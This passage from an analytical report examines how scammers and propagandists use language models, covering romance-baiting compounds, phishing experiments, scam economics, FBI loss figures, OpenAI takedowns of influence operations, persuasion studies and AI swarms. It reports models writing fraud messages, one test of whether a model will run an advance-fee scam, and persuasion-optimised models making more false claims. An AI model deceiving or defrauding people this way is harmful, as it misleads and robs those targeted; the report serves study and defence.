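Once a romance-baiting victim trusts the persona, a junior worker has to hand the conversation to a senior one. The victim opens an account on a fake trading site, which the scammers can buy ready-made for a little over $200. The site shows impressive profits, and the scammers may pay out a small withdrawal to convince the victim that it works. They then press for larger investments. When the victim tries to withdraw the money, the scammers invent taxes, fees and technical faults until the victim has nothing left or gives up.

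Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that managers would not leave this stage to a machine. The stage is short, it requires improvisation when a victim resists, and a mistake can waste weeks of work. The researchers expect people to keep handling it even if a model takes over the earlier conversation.

The scammers behind Date Bait did use ChatGPT at this stage, but with people in charge. After the receptionist had won a man's trust, a "mentor" took over and used ChatGPT to write and translate messages urging him to complete a series of "missions", each costing more than the last. The final payment was called the "kill". In one letter that a scammer shared with ChatGPT, the victim had to pay 20.5 million rupiah to correct an invented data processing error. OpenAI gives this as $12,000, but at recent exchange rates it is closer to $1,200. The scammers also used ChatGPT to write daily reports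 listing each victim, the staff assigned to him and the amount they hoped to get from him at the end.

Much of the use was office work. A scam centre, very likely in Myanmar, used ChatGPT to organise schedules, assign desks and dormitory places, draft announcements and manage its accounts. Some of its workers asked about the criminal penalties for online scams.

It is unclear how much money these operations made. The Date Bait scammers' messages suggest that they dealt with hundreds of targets at a time and took in thousands of dollars a day. The False Witness scammers seem to have taken thousands of dollars from individual victims. OpenAI could not verify either claim, and workers under pressure to meet quotas have a reason to exaggerate in their reports.

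### Do people fall for messages written by a model?

The cases do not show whether messages written by a model work better than those people wrote before. Researchers have run several experiments to try to find out, using volunteers in place of victims.

In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) studied spear phishing, which means sending phishing emails tailored to one person. They recruited 101 people, mainly around universities, and told them they would receive targeted marketing emails. Each participant gave an affiliation and a field of work. The researchers randomly assigned the participants to four groups and recorded who clicked the link in the email.

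One group received an ordinary spam email, which the researchers had toned down until email programs accepted it. Another received an email that human experts had written about research jobs for students. For the other two groups, a program built on GPT-4o searched the web for each participant and wrote a profile, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet used to write a personalized email. In one of these groups, a person could correct the result before it was sent. The program found accurate and useful information in 88% of cases and described the wrong person in 4%.

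| Email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary spam | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Fully automated | 54% |
| Automated, with human corrections | 56% |

The difference between ordinary spam and the other emails is large enough to be convincing, but the tie between the experts and the program is less so. Each group had only about 25 people, so a result of 54% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from roughly 35% to 71%. The experts' task was also easier in that they wrote a single email for their whole group, which suited an audience of students and researchers, but harder in that the email could not mention anyone's own work. The program wrote a new email for every person. About 40% of those in the automated groups who explained their reaction said that the personal details had made them trust the email. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a model can tailor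 emails well without help, but doesn't establish that it writes as persuasively as an expert with the same information.

In 2025, Reuters reporters and Fred Heiding tested whether older people, who are frequent targets of fraud, would click on links in phishing emails written with chatbots. The reporters used chatbots to write several dozen emails and chose the nine that seemed most likely to work. They and Heiding sent 268 emails to 108 volunteers from a seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California, with one to three emails going to each volunteer. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) reports that 12 volunteers, or 11%, clicked on a link, and that five of the nine emails drew at least one click.

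No comparison group received emails written by people, so the test cannot show what the chatbots added. Reuters gives a benchmark from the security company Proofpoint, which reported that 5.8% of emails succeeded when companies tested their own employees in 2024. The 11% in this test is not directly comparable, because it is a share of people, most of whom had more than one chance to click. As a share of emails, the result is 12 out of 268, or 4.5%, which is slightly below the workplace figure. Neither comparison means much, because the two groups differ in many other ways. The volunteers knew that they were in a study about emails and received several within a few days, which may have made them more careful than usual.

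These experiments measured only whether people clicked. Heiding and Lermen describe everyone who did as "compromised", but a click only opens a page. A fraudster gets paid only if the victim then enters payment details and the payment goes through. One of the twelve who clicked was Thomas Gan, a retired physician of 85. He clicked on an offer of discounts and could not explain why, since he didn't need one. He had come closer to losing money the previous Christmas, when a real scammer claimed that he owed delivery fees for a package. He entered his credit card details, but his bank blocked the $200 charge.

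The romance-baiting experiment by Gressel and colleagues came closer to a whole scam, because it tested whether trust would lead people to do what a partner asked. For a week, each participant chatted on WhatsApp with the chatbot described earlier and with a person, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. Participants believed that both were people. Of the 32 who enrolled, 10 withdrew, leaving 22. On the seventh day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app, which stood in for the fake trading site.

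The chatbot persuaded 46% of the participants (about ten people), and the human partners persuaded 18% (about four). Participants also reported more trust in the chatbot on a combined score (p = 0.007, so a gap this large would be very unlikely if there were no real difference). The gap was clearest for emotional trust. The chatbot also scored slightly higher on how reliable it seemed, but that difference could be due to chance. Participants sent the chatbot between 70% and 80% of all their messages. One called it a very good listener, and another found its company "almost addictive".

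The study doesn't show whether the chatbot would beat a real scammer. The human partners were people from the researchers' university who had six hours of training and did the chatting as part of their regular work. They didn't have months of practice in manipulation or a manager threatening them. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that real scammers would probably do better. The final requests also differed, since the chatbot recommended a productivity app and the person recommended a puzzle game, each for different reasons. Some of the difference in results may simply reflect which app people wanted.

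The experiment is more convincing as evidence that a chatbot can sustain a false identity. It did so for a week with people who had no reason to expect a machine. When it forgot a participant's name or introduced itself twice, an ordinary excuse was enough, and nearly all the participants who became suspicious eventually decided they were talking to a person. Once the researchers revealed that one partner was a program, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one. But participants had agreed to chat every day, whereas a stranger who gets an unexpected message can ignore it. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than sending someone your savings.

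Larger trials would help, but deliberately deceiving people raises ethical problems, and some recent researchers have avoided it. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (May 2026) instead asked people to rate how suspicious and how plausible emails seemed. One group saw three phishing emails written by a model and another saw three real ones from an industry database, each set mixed with two harmless emails. The researchers said explicitly that they were not trying to measure how well phishing works. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026) uses simulated conversations, with no human victims, to test whether a model will run a scam that asks buyers on an online marketplace for a fee in advance. It records how often the simulated victim pays and how much. This measures the model's willingness to defraud, but not whether a person would believe it.

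### What happens when a conversation costs cents

Even if a model is no more persuasive than a person, it may make a scam profitable by making each attempt cheap. The calculation is simple. A scammer breaks even when the average income from an attempt equals its cost, so

break-even success rate = cost of one attempt ÷ money taken from each victim who pays.

Suppose each victim who pays loses $136, an industry estimate that Heiding and colleagues use for phishing. They also give average hourly wages of $34.55 in the United States and $5.47 in Russia. In the table, the 50 cents for a conversation with a model is an assumption, and the 5 cents is close to what they paid to research, write and send one automated email.

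| One attempt | Cost | Break-even success rate |
|---|---|---|
| An hour's work at the US wage | $34.55 | 25%, or 1 in 4 |
| An hour's work at the Russian wage | $5.47 | 4%, or 1 in 25 |
| A conversation held by a model | $0.50 | 0.37%, or 1 in 272 |
| One automated email | $0.05 | 0.037%, or 1 in 2,720 |

For a scam to be worth running, a scammer who pays somebody $5.47 for each conversation has to succeed with one person in 25. At 50 cents per conversation, one in 272 is enough. The cost never falls to zero because, as *I Do Intend to Deliver* points out, the scammer has to pay for the tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) in every conversation.

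Heiding and colleagues also estimated profits. They had no credible figure for how many people who click then lose money, so they borrowed one from legitimate marketing, where a typical business turns 2.35% of its visitors into customers. With this figure, a 54% click rate and $136 per victim, an automated email would bring in about $1.72. It costs 5 cents and takes a minute of somebody's time. The experts' email would bring in about the same but take half an hour to produce, so it would lose money even at the Russian wage. Building the automated system would take an estimated 260 hours and cost about $16,000, which a scammer would recover only after emailing about 10,000 people.

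These estimates are biased in favor of the language model. They count half an hour of expert work for each recipient, although in the experiment the whole group received the same email. They also assume that strangers would click as often as the volunteers did. If the click rate is 4.5%, as in the Reuters test, the income from each email falls to about 14 cents. At the Russian wage, the email and the minute of work also cost about 14 cents, so the profit disappears. Combining two such different studies is crude, but it shows roughly how much the estimates depend on numbers that nobody has measured on real victims.

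The savings matter much less when each victim loses a large sum. The average investment fraud complaint in the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) involved a loss of roughly $118,500. A scammer who pays for 100 hours of conversation at the Russian wage spends $547, and breaks even if about one attempt in 217 succeeds. Compounds that use forced labour may pay less. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that cost was the main obstacle to full automation, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than a model. This fits Hughes and colleagues' finding that AI has spread mostly in schemes that earn very little from each attempt.

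If models become cheaper than forced labour, scammers might also choose different victims. They now drop people with modest savings early, because weeks of conversation would cost too much. If a conversation cost a few dollars at most, they would have less reason to drop anyone.

### The FBI's figures

In 2025, the FBI reported losses from AI-related crimes for the first time. Its Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received 22,364 AI-related complaints that year, with losses of $893,346,472. These made up about 2.2% of the 1,008,597 complaints it received and 4.3% of the $20.877 billion in total losses.

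| Type of crime | All reported losses | AI-related losses | AI-related share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical or customer support | $2,135 million | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and other confidence fraud | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Employment fraud | $363 million | $13 million | 3.5% |
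| Phishing and spoofing | $216 million | $10 million | 4.8% |
| All complaints, including other types | $20,877 million | $893 million | 4.3% |

Investment fraud accounts for 71% of the AI-related losses. Phishing accounts for little, although it was the most frequently reported crime of the year. But each complaint counts under only one type, so if a phishing message led someone to a fake trading site, the loss may appear under investment fraud. People aged 60 and over reported $352 million, or about 39%, of the AI-related losses.

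The $893 million includes the whole loss from every complaint the FBI calls "AI related", which means that the information reported contains a reference to artificial intelligence. The FBI doesn't require evidence that the criminal used AI, so the figure doesn't measure how much AI cost victims. The label also covers much more than language models. Victims could mention AI because they saw a fake video of a celebrity, heard a cloned voice, suspected that a chatbot was writing the messages, or lost money on a fake trading program that the scammers advertised as using AI.

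The label also misses cases, because victims can report only what they noticed. A person who spent two months writing to a compound worker would not normally know that ChatGPT had polished every message. The FBI contrasts the $632 million with total investment losses of more than $8 billion, and takes the gap as a sign that many victims do not realise how much AI was involved. That may well be true, given how routinely compound workers use ChatGPT, but the gap does not prove it, because scams that used no AI could also account for the difference.

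Even a perfect count of scams that used AI would not measure how much AI added to losses. Suppose a scam compound uses messages translated by ChatGPT to take $100,000 from someone. AI added nothing to the loss if the compound would have taken the same amount with an ordinary translation program, but it added all of it if the compound would otherwise never have reached the victim. To tell which is true, one would have to know how many people the compound would have defrauded without ChatGPT.

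An estimate of AI's net effect on scam losses would also have to subtract the losses that AI prevented. OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it for scams. This figure reflects well on OpenAI's product, but the company doesn't explain how it arrived at it. The figure also counts uses rather than money, and a scammer may use the result of a single request in messages to thousands of people.

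The trend in total losses also doesn't show whether AI made a difference. Losses reported to IC3 rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $6.9 billion in 2021 and $10.3 billion in 2022, almost entirely before ChatGPT appeared at the end of that year. They then rose to $12.5 billion in 2023, $16.6 billion in 2024 and $20.9 billion in 2025, but each of these increases was smaller in percentage terms than the two before ChatGPT. Many other things changed in those years, including the spread of cryptocurrency, so AI may still have contributed to the losses, but the 26% rise in 2025 is poor evidence that it did. The FBI did not use its AI label in 2023 or 2024, so there is no trend in AI-labelled losses to examine yet.

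IC3 also only hears from people who file complaints, most of whom are American. Gressel and colleagues cite a worldwide estimate that criminals laundered more than $75 billion in stolen cryptocurrency through accounts linked to scams within four years. This figure does not separate scams that used AI from those that didn't.

### Harms other than money

Some of the worst harm hardly appears in these totals. In 2025, IC3 received 214 AI-related complaints about crimes against children, with reported losses of just $9,866. The 1,764 AI-related complaints about extortion involved only about $2.9 million. Extortion includes sextortion, in which criminals threaten to publish sexual pictures of someone unless the victim sends money or more pictures. IC3 received more than 75,000 reports of sextortion that year, with or without AI, and forwarded more than 5,700 that involved minors. The FBI notes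 that shame and fear often keep victims from asking for help. Any AI used in these cases may be an image generator rather than a language model.

Criminals can also want something other than money. The FBI says people who disguise their voices in online job interviews generally seem to want access to a company's private computer network. The losses that victims report in such cases may be small compared with the damage an intruder can do later.

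Victims of romance-baiting lose a relationship as well as their savings. Even in the week-long experiment by Gressel and colleagues, where nobody lost money, one participant wrote afterwards, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real." Real victims often learn that the relationship was fake when they discover that their money is gone. Some then seek help and find people like the fake lawyers of False Witness. The FBI warned that the fake-lawyer scam preyed on earlier victims, particularly older ones, who were desperate to recover their losses.

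The workers who write the messages are often victims too. Many came to the compounds through trafficking or false job offers, and managers threaten them with violence when they miss their quotas. Inflated charges for food and other necessities keep them in debt, and one insider's bill included a charge for "breathing seaside air". A model that held every conversation could replace these workers, but police would then have fewer compounds to raid. Thousands of people are still trapped in the compounds, and many of them use ChatGPT while messaging targets.

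## How language models are used in disinformation and propaganda

Propagandists need an audience and seldom learn whether they changed anyone's mind, whereas scammers need only one victim at a time and know from the payment that their messages worked. Most of the public evidence on how propagandists use language models comes from providers, above all OpenAI, which bans the accounts it catches and describes some of them in reports. OpenAI can see what these users asked ChatGPT to do, but its investigators have to search social media and news sites like anyone else to find out what happened to the text. They also see little of what propagandists do with models on their own computers.

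### From the plan to the progress report

In October 2025, a user whom OpenAI links to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan an influence operation against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister that month and had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia. The draft plan had six elements, including using fake email accounts to send Japanese politicians complaints from supposed foreign residents, and using anger about American tariffs to distract people from relations with China. ChatGPT refused to help, but the campaign went ahead anyway. At the end of the month, the same user asked ChatGPT to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. The user's other reports mention experiments with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese open-weight models that the teams involved could run themselves.

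Another user worked for Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. The user asked ChatGPT to edit a proposal for what looked like an election interference team in Africa, with local agents and large public events. The most ambitious project had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. OpenAI found no sign that anyone had carried out these plans.

Operators often choose a subject that people are already arguing about. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a group, probably employed by a private Chinese company that works for provincial governments, that posted about data centres and American electricity bills. Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026) quotes Ben Nimmo, an OpenAI investigator, as saying that "the debate existed already."

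Propagandists use language models for writing much as scammers do, to turn a brief in one language into fluent text in another and to produce many versions at once. Rybar's main user typed requests in Russian and received batches of English comments, which then appeared on X and Telegram accounts with no declared connection to the network. In an operation OpenAI calls "Trolling Stone", people in several countries defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. They used ChatGPT to translate articles about the case into Argentinian Spanish, and then to write comments under those articles. They also posted complaints about *Rolling Stone*'s coverage of Rudnev under the magazine's posts about music.

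Some operators edited the text to make it look less like a language model had written it. On one Ghanaian news site, these edits garbled a sentence.

Propagandists also need authors whom readers will accept. More than 50 articles, many of them on African news sites, appeared under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a graduate of the University of Bergen. OpenAI found no trace of him in Norwegian research databases, and the photograph used for him also appeared on the profile of a law student in St Petersburg. The user behind this operation, "No Bell", wrote in English but sometimes pasted in a manager's Russian comments on the drafts. The Chinese group had its writers pose as mothers, students, clerks and investors living in America.

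A more elaborate approach is to invent an institution. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the International Burke Institute, which called itself an expert community in Israel. Its website ranked countries on a "sovereignty index" that favoured Russia. Of 36 articles that OpenAI checked, 34 were copies of other people's work, and one on migration carried the name of an Australian professor of food science. The site also listed at least three current or former experts of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research organisation. According to the Council's *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, none of them had heard of the institute. The operators took most of the research from human scholars and used ChatGPT mainly for social media posts promoting the site.

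A model can help with the routine work of posting. The Chinese group asked ChatGPT for code to log in to several platforms automatically and manage interactions there. But a model can't supply an account that people already follow. In the Rybar case, OpenAI found that one request produced seven tweets, and six different accounts each posted one of them. The most viewed tweet got more than 150,000 views from an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least viewed got 57 from an account with 827. Six tweets are a small sample, and their wording differed, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap in views.

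Influence operators without a following can try to reach a newspaper's readers instead. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, published by the news site The Record, describes an Iranian group that used ChatGPT to improve long articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran. The group also used ChatGPT to write the emails offering these articles to editors.

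Finally, propagandists use language models to write internal reports about their work. One Chinese operation in 2025 used ChatGPT to write performance reviews as well as posts, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025). A Russian operation in Latin America used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to an unknown superior. These reports give investigators a rare inside view, but their writers want to look successful. Lautman (2026), in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*, notes that the Russian operators took credit for events they had played no part in.

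### How far the operations reached

OpenAI rates most of these operations on the Breakout Scale, which Nimmo devised before he joined the company. The scale runs from category 1, where an operation stays on one platform, to category 6, where it leads to a policy change, some other concrete action or a call for violence. In category 3 an operation reaches several communities on several platforms, in category 4 it gets into the mainstream media, and in category 5 prominent people pick up its stories.

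| Operation | Output | Known reach | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, against Takaichi | Memes, videos and posts under shared hashtags | At most 4 views for a YouTube video and 108 for a meme on the art site Pixiv | Not rated |
| China, on data centres | Comments and comic strips | Little or no engagement | Not rated separately |
| China, on technology and tariffs | Comments and cartoons | Little or no engagement for most posts | 1 |
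| Russia, International Burke Institute | Posts promoting the fake institute | Few views for typical posts, but 10,000 to 20,000 followers for most of its Telegram channels | Low 3 |
| Russia, Rybar | Posts in several languages | From 57 to more than 150,000 views within one batch | High 3 |
| Several countries, "Trolling Stone" | Articles and comments on Rudnev | Fewer than ten reactions to a typical Facebook post; some articles in regional Argentinian outlets | Low 4 |
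| Russia, "No Bell" | Articles and Facebook posts on Africa | About 3,000 followers for its largest Facebook page; 53 articles under Godsin's name | Low 4 |
| Iran, fake journalists | Almost 100 articles; batches of comments | About a dozen outlets for the articles; few views for the comments | 4 for articles, 2 for comments |
| Russia, Latin America | Forgeries, and over 60 articles from a front research centre | Fact-checks, official denials and a reaction from a Polish politician | 5 |

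The scale measures how far a story travels, but gives little indication of how many people read or believed it. An operation can reach category 4 through an article on a small regional news site, while the operation behind the tweet with 150,000 views is in category 3.

The Russian operation in Latin America was the first in category 5 that OpenAI had disrupted. Its operators used a fake persona, Mia Clark, to control the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. They hired salaried local researchers. OpenAI believes these employees did not know they were working for Russians, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) quotes its view that they produced most of the centre's original content. The wider operation mainly aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation, though some of it seemed designed to influence politics in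 countries such as Argentina and Bolivia.

According to Antoniuk, the operators used ChatGPT to write scripts for audio clips and forged documents meant to look like leaks, and some of this material later appeared online. A few of the false claims became prominent enough that fact-checkers examined them and officials denied them.

The operators claimed that in May 2026 they emailed schools in Lima while posing as the regional education authority. The emails told the schools to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles resent. The operators also claimed that some schools complied and sent back photographs. OpenAI found stories about such events in the Peruvian and Polish press, and a Polish member of the European Parliament reacted to them. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations*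 (2026), a summary of OpenAI's findings, adds that in most cases OpenAI did not see the operators use its models to create campaign content. The operation with the greatest reach therefore relied more on tricking people into helping than on machine-written text.

The Iranian group also got further with editors than on social media. Its seven invented journalists included Ervin B. Hoskins, "an American freelance writer" whose Instagram account was based in Iran. *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) reports that Hoskins was published in a small Florida newspaper, in Middle East Monitor and on Daily Kos, an American political site. His Daily Kos pieces did not need an editor's approval, because they ran in a community section that staff do not review before publication. One of the group's outlets had almost two million followers on Facebook, but nobody outside the outlet knows how many of them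 opened an article by an invented journalist. The group's comments in English and Persian drew few likes or replies.

The Chinese law enforcement user recorded that one unit had made more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of those posts, or 0.3%, received more than 300 shares or comments. Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, likewise describes in *Cheap Tricks* AI-assisted campaigns that produced large quantities of poor material and got little engagement. This support is useful because OpenAI has an interest in finding that its product does not help propagandists much.

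An operation can still do harm without an audience. The same Chinese user described more than 100 tactics for wearing down dissidents. Operators spread a fake obituary and photographs of a gravestone for the activist Jie Lijian, who was alive. They claimed to have provoked another critic, Hui Bo, into arguments on X and then filed thousands of complaints about his replies. X had restricted Hui's account by November 2025, though OpenAI could not confirm that the complaints were the cause. Some of the user's reports mentioned dissidents who posted less or gave up altogether. View counts don't measure this kind of harm, because the campaign was aimed at a handful of people who could hardly avoid seeing it.

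### Misleading people with true facts

The Chinese campaign about data centres shows how propaganda can work without a false claim about its subject. The people running it asked ChatGPT for comic strips about a capacity auction, in which an electricity grid operator pays power stations in advance to be available when demand is highest. Their source was a report in a real regional newspaper. The strips and comments blamed rising prices on data centres and AI, and pointed out that ordinary households would ultimately pay. Accounts that were probably fake posted them on X next to links to real news stories.

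The links led to real reporting on the auctions and on the demand from data centres. The writers deceived readers about who was speaking and why. Someone who sees several seemingly American accounts complain about electricity bills may conclude that their neighbours are angry, when a contractor's employees in China wrote every comment. The selection of facts can also mislead. The writers' job was to turn Americans against the industry, so they had no reason to mention other causes of high bills or anything a town might gain from a data centre.

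OpenAI is not a neutral judge of this campaign, because it needs data centres and would like fewer people to object to them. It does call the wider debate legitimate in its report, and a true complaint about electricity prices is still true when a foreign contractor repeats it. By contrast, a connected network of accounts described in the same report claimed that their ChatGPT data had been stolen and that this had damaged their lives, which OpenAI says was entirely false.

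### One propaganda site before and after

Most investigations describe what operators do with a model but do not compare it with what the same people did without one. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) could make this comparison for DCWeekly, a website with ties to Russia that posed as an American news outlet. Its operators had been filling it with articles copied from elsewhere. In September 2023 they began using OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite other outlets' stories, often with a political slant. They carelessly left some of their instructions to the model in the published text.

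After the change, the site published more than twice as many articles a day and covered a wider range of subjects. The researchers showed 880 American adults articles from before and after the change. The later articles were about as persuasive and credible as the earlier ones.

This is better evidence than a laboratory demonstration, since real propagandists chose and published the articles. But it compares one website with its own past, and the operators may have changed other things in the same month, such as their budget or staff. The survey compared articles that people had been asked to read, so it could not show whether the extra articles brought the site more readers.

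Another purpose of most of those articles may have been to make DCWeekly look like an ordinary news site, so that readers would be more likely to believe the false stories it published. BBC News (2023), in *How pro-Russian 'yacht' propaganda influenced US debate over Ukraine aid*, traced a false story that associates of Ukraine's president had bought two luxury yachts with American aid money. DCWeekly helped to spread the story, and some American politicians repeated it.

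### Can a model change people's minds?

Researchers have tested persuasion more directly by giving people text from a model and then asking for their opinions. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3, so their results are now mainly of historical interest. They took six articles from covert campaigns that investigators had traced to Russia or Iran, and had the model write new articles making the same arguments. In a survey of 8,221 Americans, 24.4% of people who had not read an article on a given subject agreed with the propaganda's main claim, compared with 47.4% of those who read the original and 43.5% of those who read GPT-3's version. When a person improved the instructions or discarded the weaker articles, GPT-3's propaganda could be as persuasive as the original.

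By 2025 researchers were studying conversations, in which a model can answer objections. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments, which covered nearly 77,000 people in the United Kingdom, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, in most cases talked to a model that argued for one side, and then rated the statement again. A conversation changed people's ratings between 41% and 52% more than a 200-word message from the same model. About two-fifths of the effect remained a month later.

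The researchers also looked for what made some models more persuasive than others. Giving a model personal information about the participants added less than one point, although many people had feared that models would tailor their arguments to each person's weaknesses. Larger models did somewhat better. Much bigger gains came from further training for persuasion, which raised the effect by up to 51%, and from instructions, which raised it by up to 27%. The best instructions told the model to provide plenty of facts and evidence. With everything optimised for persuasion, the average shift was 15.9 points, and 26.1 points among people who had disagreed at the start. Persuasion training also made a small open-weight model about as persuasive as GPT-4o, so an operator could run a persuasive model without any provider monitoring its use.

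The researchers checked more than 466,000 claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. When they told one version of GPT-4o to give facts and evidence, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. They did not test whether the model could have answered correctly when asked plainly, so it is unclear how many of the false claims were lies in the sense used here and how many were hallucinations.

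*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested the same approach on voters before real elections. Each participant talked to a model that supported one of the two leading candidates.

| Election | Participants | Shift towards the model's candidate among the other side's voters, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 2,306 | 3.9 points for Kamala Harris, 1.5 for Donald Trump |
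| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | About 10 points |
| Poland, 2025 | 2,118 | About 10 points |

The shift towards Harris was roughly four times the usual effect of television advertisements tested in earlier American campaigns. As in the British experiments, the models persuaded mainly with facts and evidence, and a model not allowed to use them was much less persuasive. Most of the claims were accurate, but in all three countries, models arguing for the candidate on the right made more false claims than those arguing for the candidate on the left, though they had the same instructions to persuade.

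### Why a paid conversation is not a campaign

Participants in these experiments had agreed to take part and expected payment. In the British experiments they had to exchange only two messages with the model, but conversations averaged about seven messages and nine minutes, so many participants seem to have been interested. A propagandist, however, first has to get people to open an article or answer a stranger when they have many other things to look at on their screens.

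The difference is easier to see as a calculation:

average change in a population = share of people reached × average change among those reached.

If a million people see a link to a persuasive chatbot, one in a thousand talks to it, and those who do shift by 10 points, the average shift across the million is 0.01 points. The experiments measure how far people shift when all of them talk to the chatbot. The view counts in OpenAI's cases suggest that for most covert campaigns, the share of people who engage is tiny.

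The two factors also affect each other. Experiments assign arguments at random, so some participants hear the case against the side they support. Outside experiments, people who choose to read a partisan site often agree with it already, so it can't change their views much. They also hear replies from rivals, journalists and friends, which participants don't hear during a nine-minute conversation with a language model. A covert campaign would therefore probably have a smaller effect than the experiments found, though the results may be a fair guide to the effect of a chatbot that people trust and choose to consult.

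### The argument about swarms

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026), a policy article in *Science*, argues that future operations may not have this problem. Some of the researchers who wrote it also worked on the persuasion experiments. They define a swarm as a large group of AI-controlled personas that pursue a common goal, each with a lasting identity and a memory. The personas would vary what they write, observe how people respond and adjust, with hardly any human supervision.

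The personas in such a swarm would join online communities, take part in ordinary conversation and gradually start to agree with one another about politics. To real members, it would look as if many independent people held the same view. Since people often judge what is true or acceptable by what others seem to think, some would adopt the view and others would keep quiet. The swarm could also fill the web with text that later language models are trained on, so that ordinary chatbots would repeat its claims to people who had never encountered the personas.

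In *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argue that fears about generative AI and misinformation are overblown. They accept that models make false content cheaper to produce, but say that there was already far more of it than anyone could read, and that most people see little of it because they get their news from established sources. The minority who consume a lot of it seek it out and could always find enough. On this view, demand limits misinformation much more than supply does, so more supply should change little. In *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025), Simon and Altay extend the argument to elections, adding that political persuasion is difficult with or without AI.

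OpenAI's investigators have mostly found what sceptics would expect. *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) reported no significant increase in the audience of the operations it described. Nimmo said at the time, in an interview carried by LAist, that operators would struggle without distribution systems that could put their content in front of people credibly. More than two years later, the lack of such systems explains most of the low ratings in the table.

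The sceptics' argument is weaker for campaigns that do not depend on people seeking out misinformation. Readers of a regional newspaper may read Iranian propaganda they were not looking for if an editor prints it. Members of a hobby forum may likewise read propaganda about an election if it comes from a persona they have known for months. The two sides mainly disagree about whether AI can help propaganda reach people, by building relationships and reputations that used to take people years to build, or can only produce the propaganda.

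Some operators appear to want to build swarms. A report that the Chinese contractors gave to ChatGPT for editing recommends long-lived Facebook personas that post about daily life, support one another's posts and slowly build trust. But the contractors still needed a good deal of manual work to run their accounts, and almost nobody responded. Accounts are also still harder to keep running than text is to produce. By the operators' own count, platforms removed almost 200 of the accounts in the Takaichi campaign within a few days. A swarm would need many more accounts to survive for months.

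No published case yet matches the swarm that Schroeder and colleagues describe. This gives the sceptics some support, since language models capable of running a persona have been available for years, but a successful swarm would also be harder to notice than the clumsy operations that investigators catch. The available evidence supports the sceptics on mass posting but does not settle what long-running automated personas could do.

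### Elections in 2025 and 2026

Before Moldova's parliamentary election in September 2025, an undercover BBC reporter joined a pro-Russian network that offered participants about $170 a month to post propaganda against the governing party (BBC News, 2025, *How Russian-funded fake news network aims to disrupt election in Europe*). The organisers taught participants to use ChatGPT for their posts. The BBC linked the network to 90 TikTok accounts, which had received more than 23 million views since January 2025 in a country of about 2.4 million people.

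This is a far larger audience than most of the operations in OpenAI's reports reached, and at least some of the accounts belonged to real Moldovans. However, one person can account for hundreds of views, and many views may have come from abroad. The governing party kept its majority with just over half of the vote. The result alone doesn't show whether the party would have done better without the campaign or whether the campaign angered as many voters as it convinced.

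In August 2025, Rybar's user also asked ChatGPT for comments on an article accusing Germany of building an influence network in Moldova. Three of the comments appeared on Telegram. Earlier that year, Russian users had produced material about Germany's election. Cybersecurity Help's *OpenAI bans accounts linked to Russian and Chinese threat actors exploiting ChatGPT* lists the election operation but does not give its audience size.

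In June 2026, five months before the US midterm elections, OpenAI published its account of the data-centre campaign. By then the operators had taken up a current political issue but had attracted almost no attention. The Iranian articles about the war between the United States and Iran kept appearing until October, and reached more people because genuine outlets printed them.

None of these investigations estimates how many votes an operation changed. To do that, researchers would have to compare the votes of people who saw the material with those of similar people who did not, and only the platforms have data on who saw it.

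## Detecting misuse from accounts, messages and payments

Existing defences against scams and propaganda do not depend on knowing whether a model lied. An AI provider can ban an account because of how its owner behaves, an email service can block a message because of a link in it, and a bank can stop a payment without reading the conversation that led to it. An operator who runs an open-weight model privately avoids the AI provider entirely, but still has to get a message to somebody and, in a scam, collect the money.

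### How providers find operators

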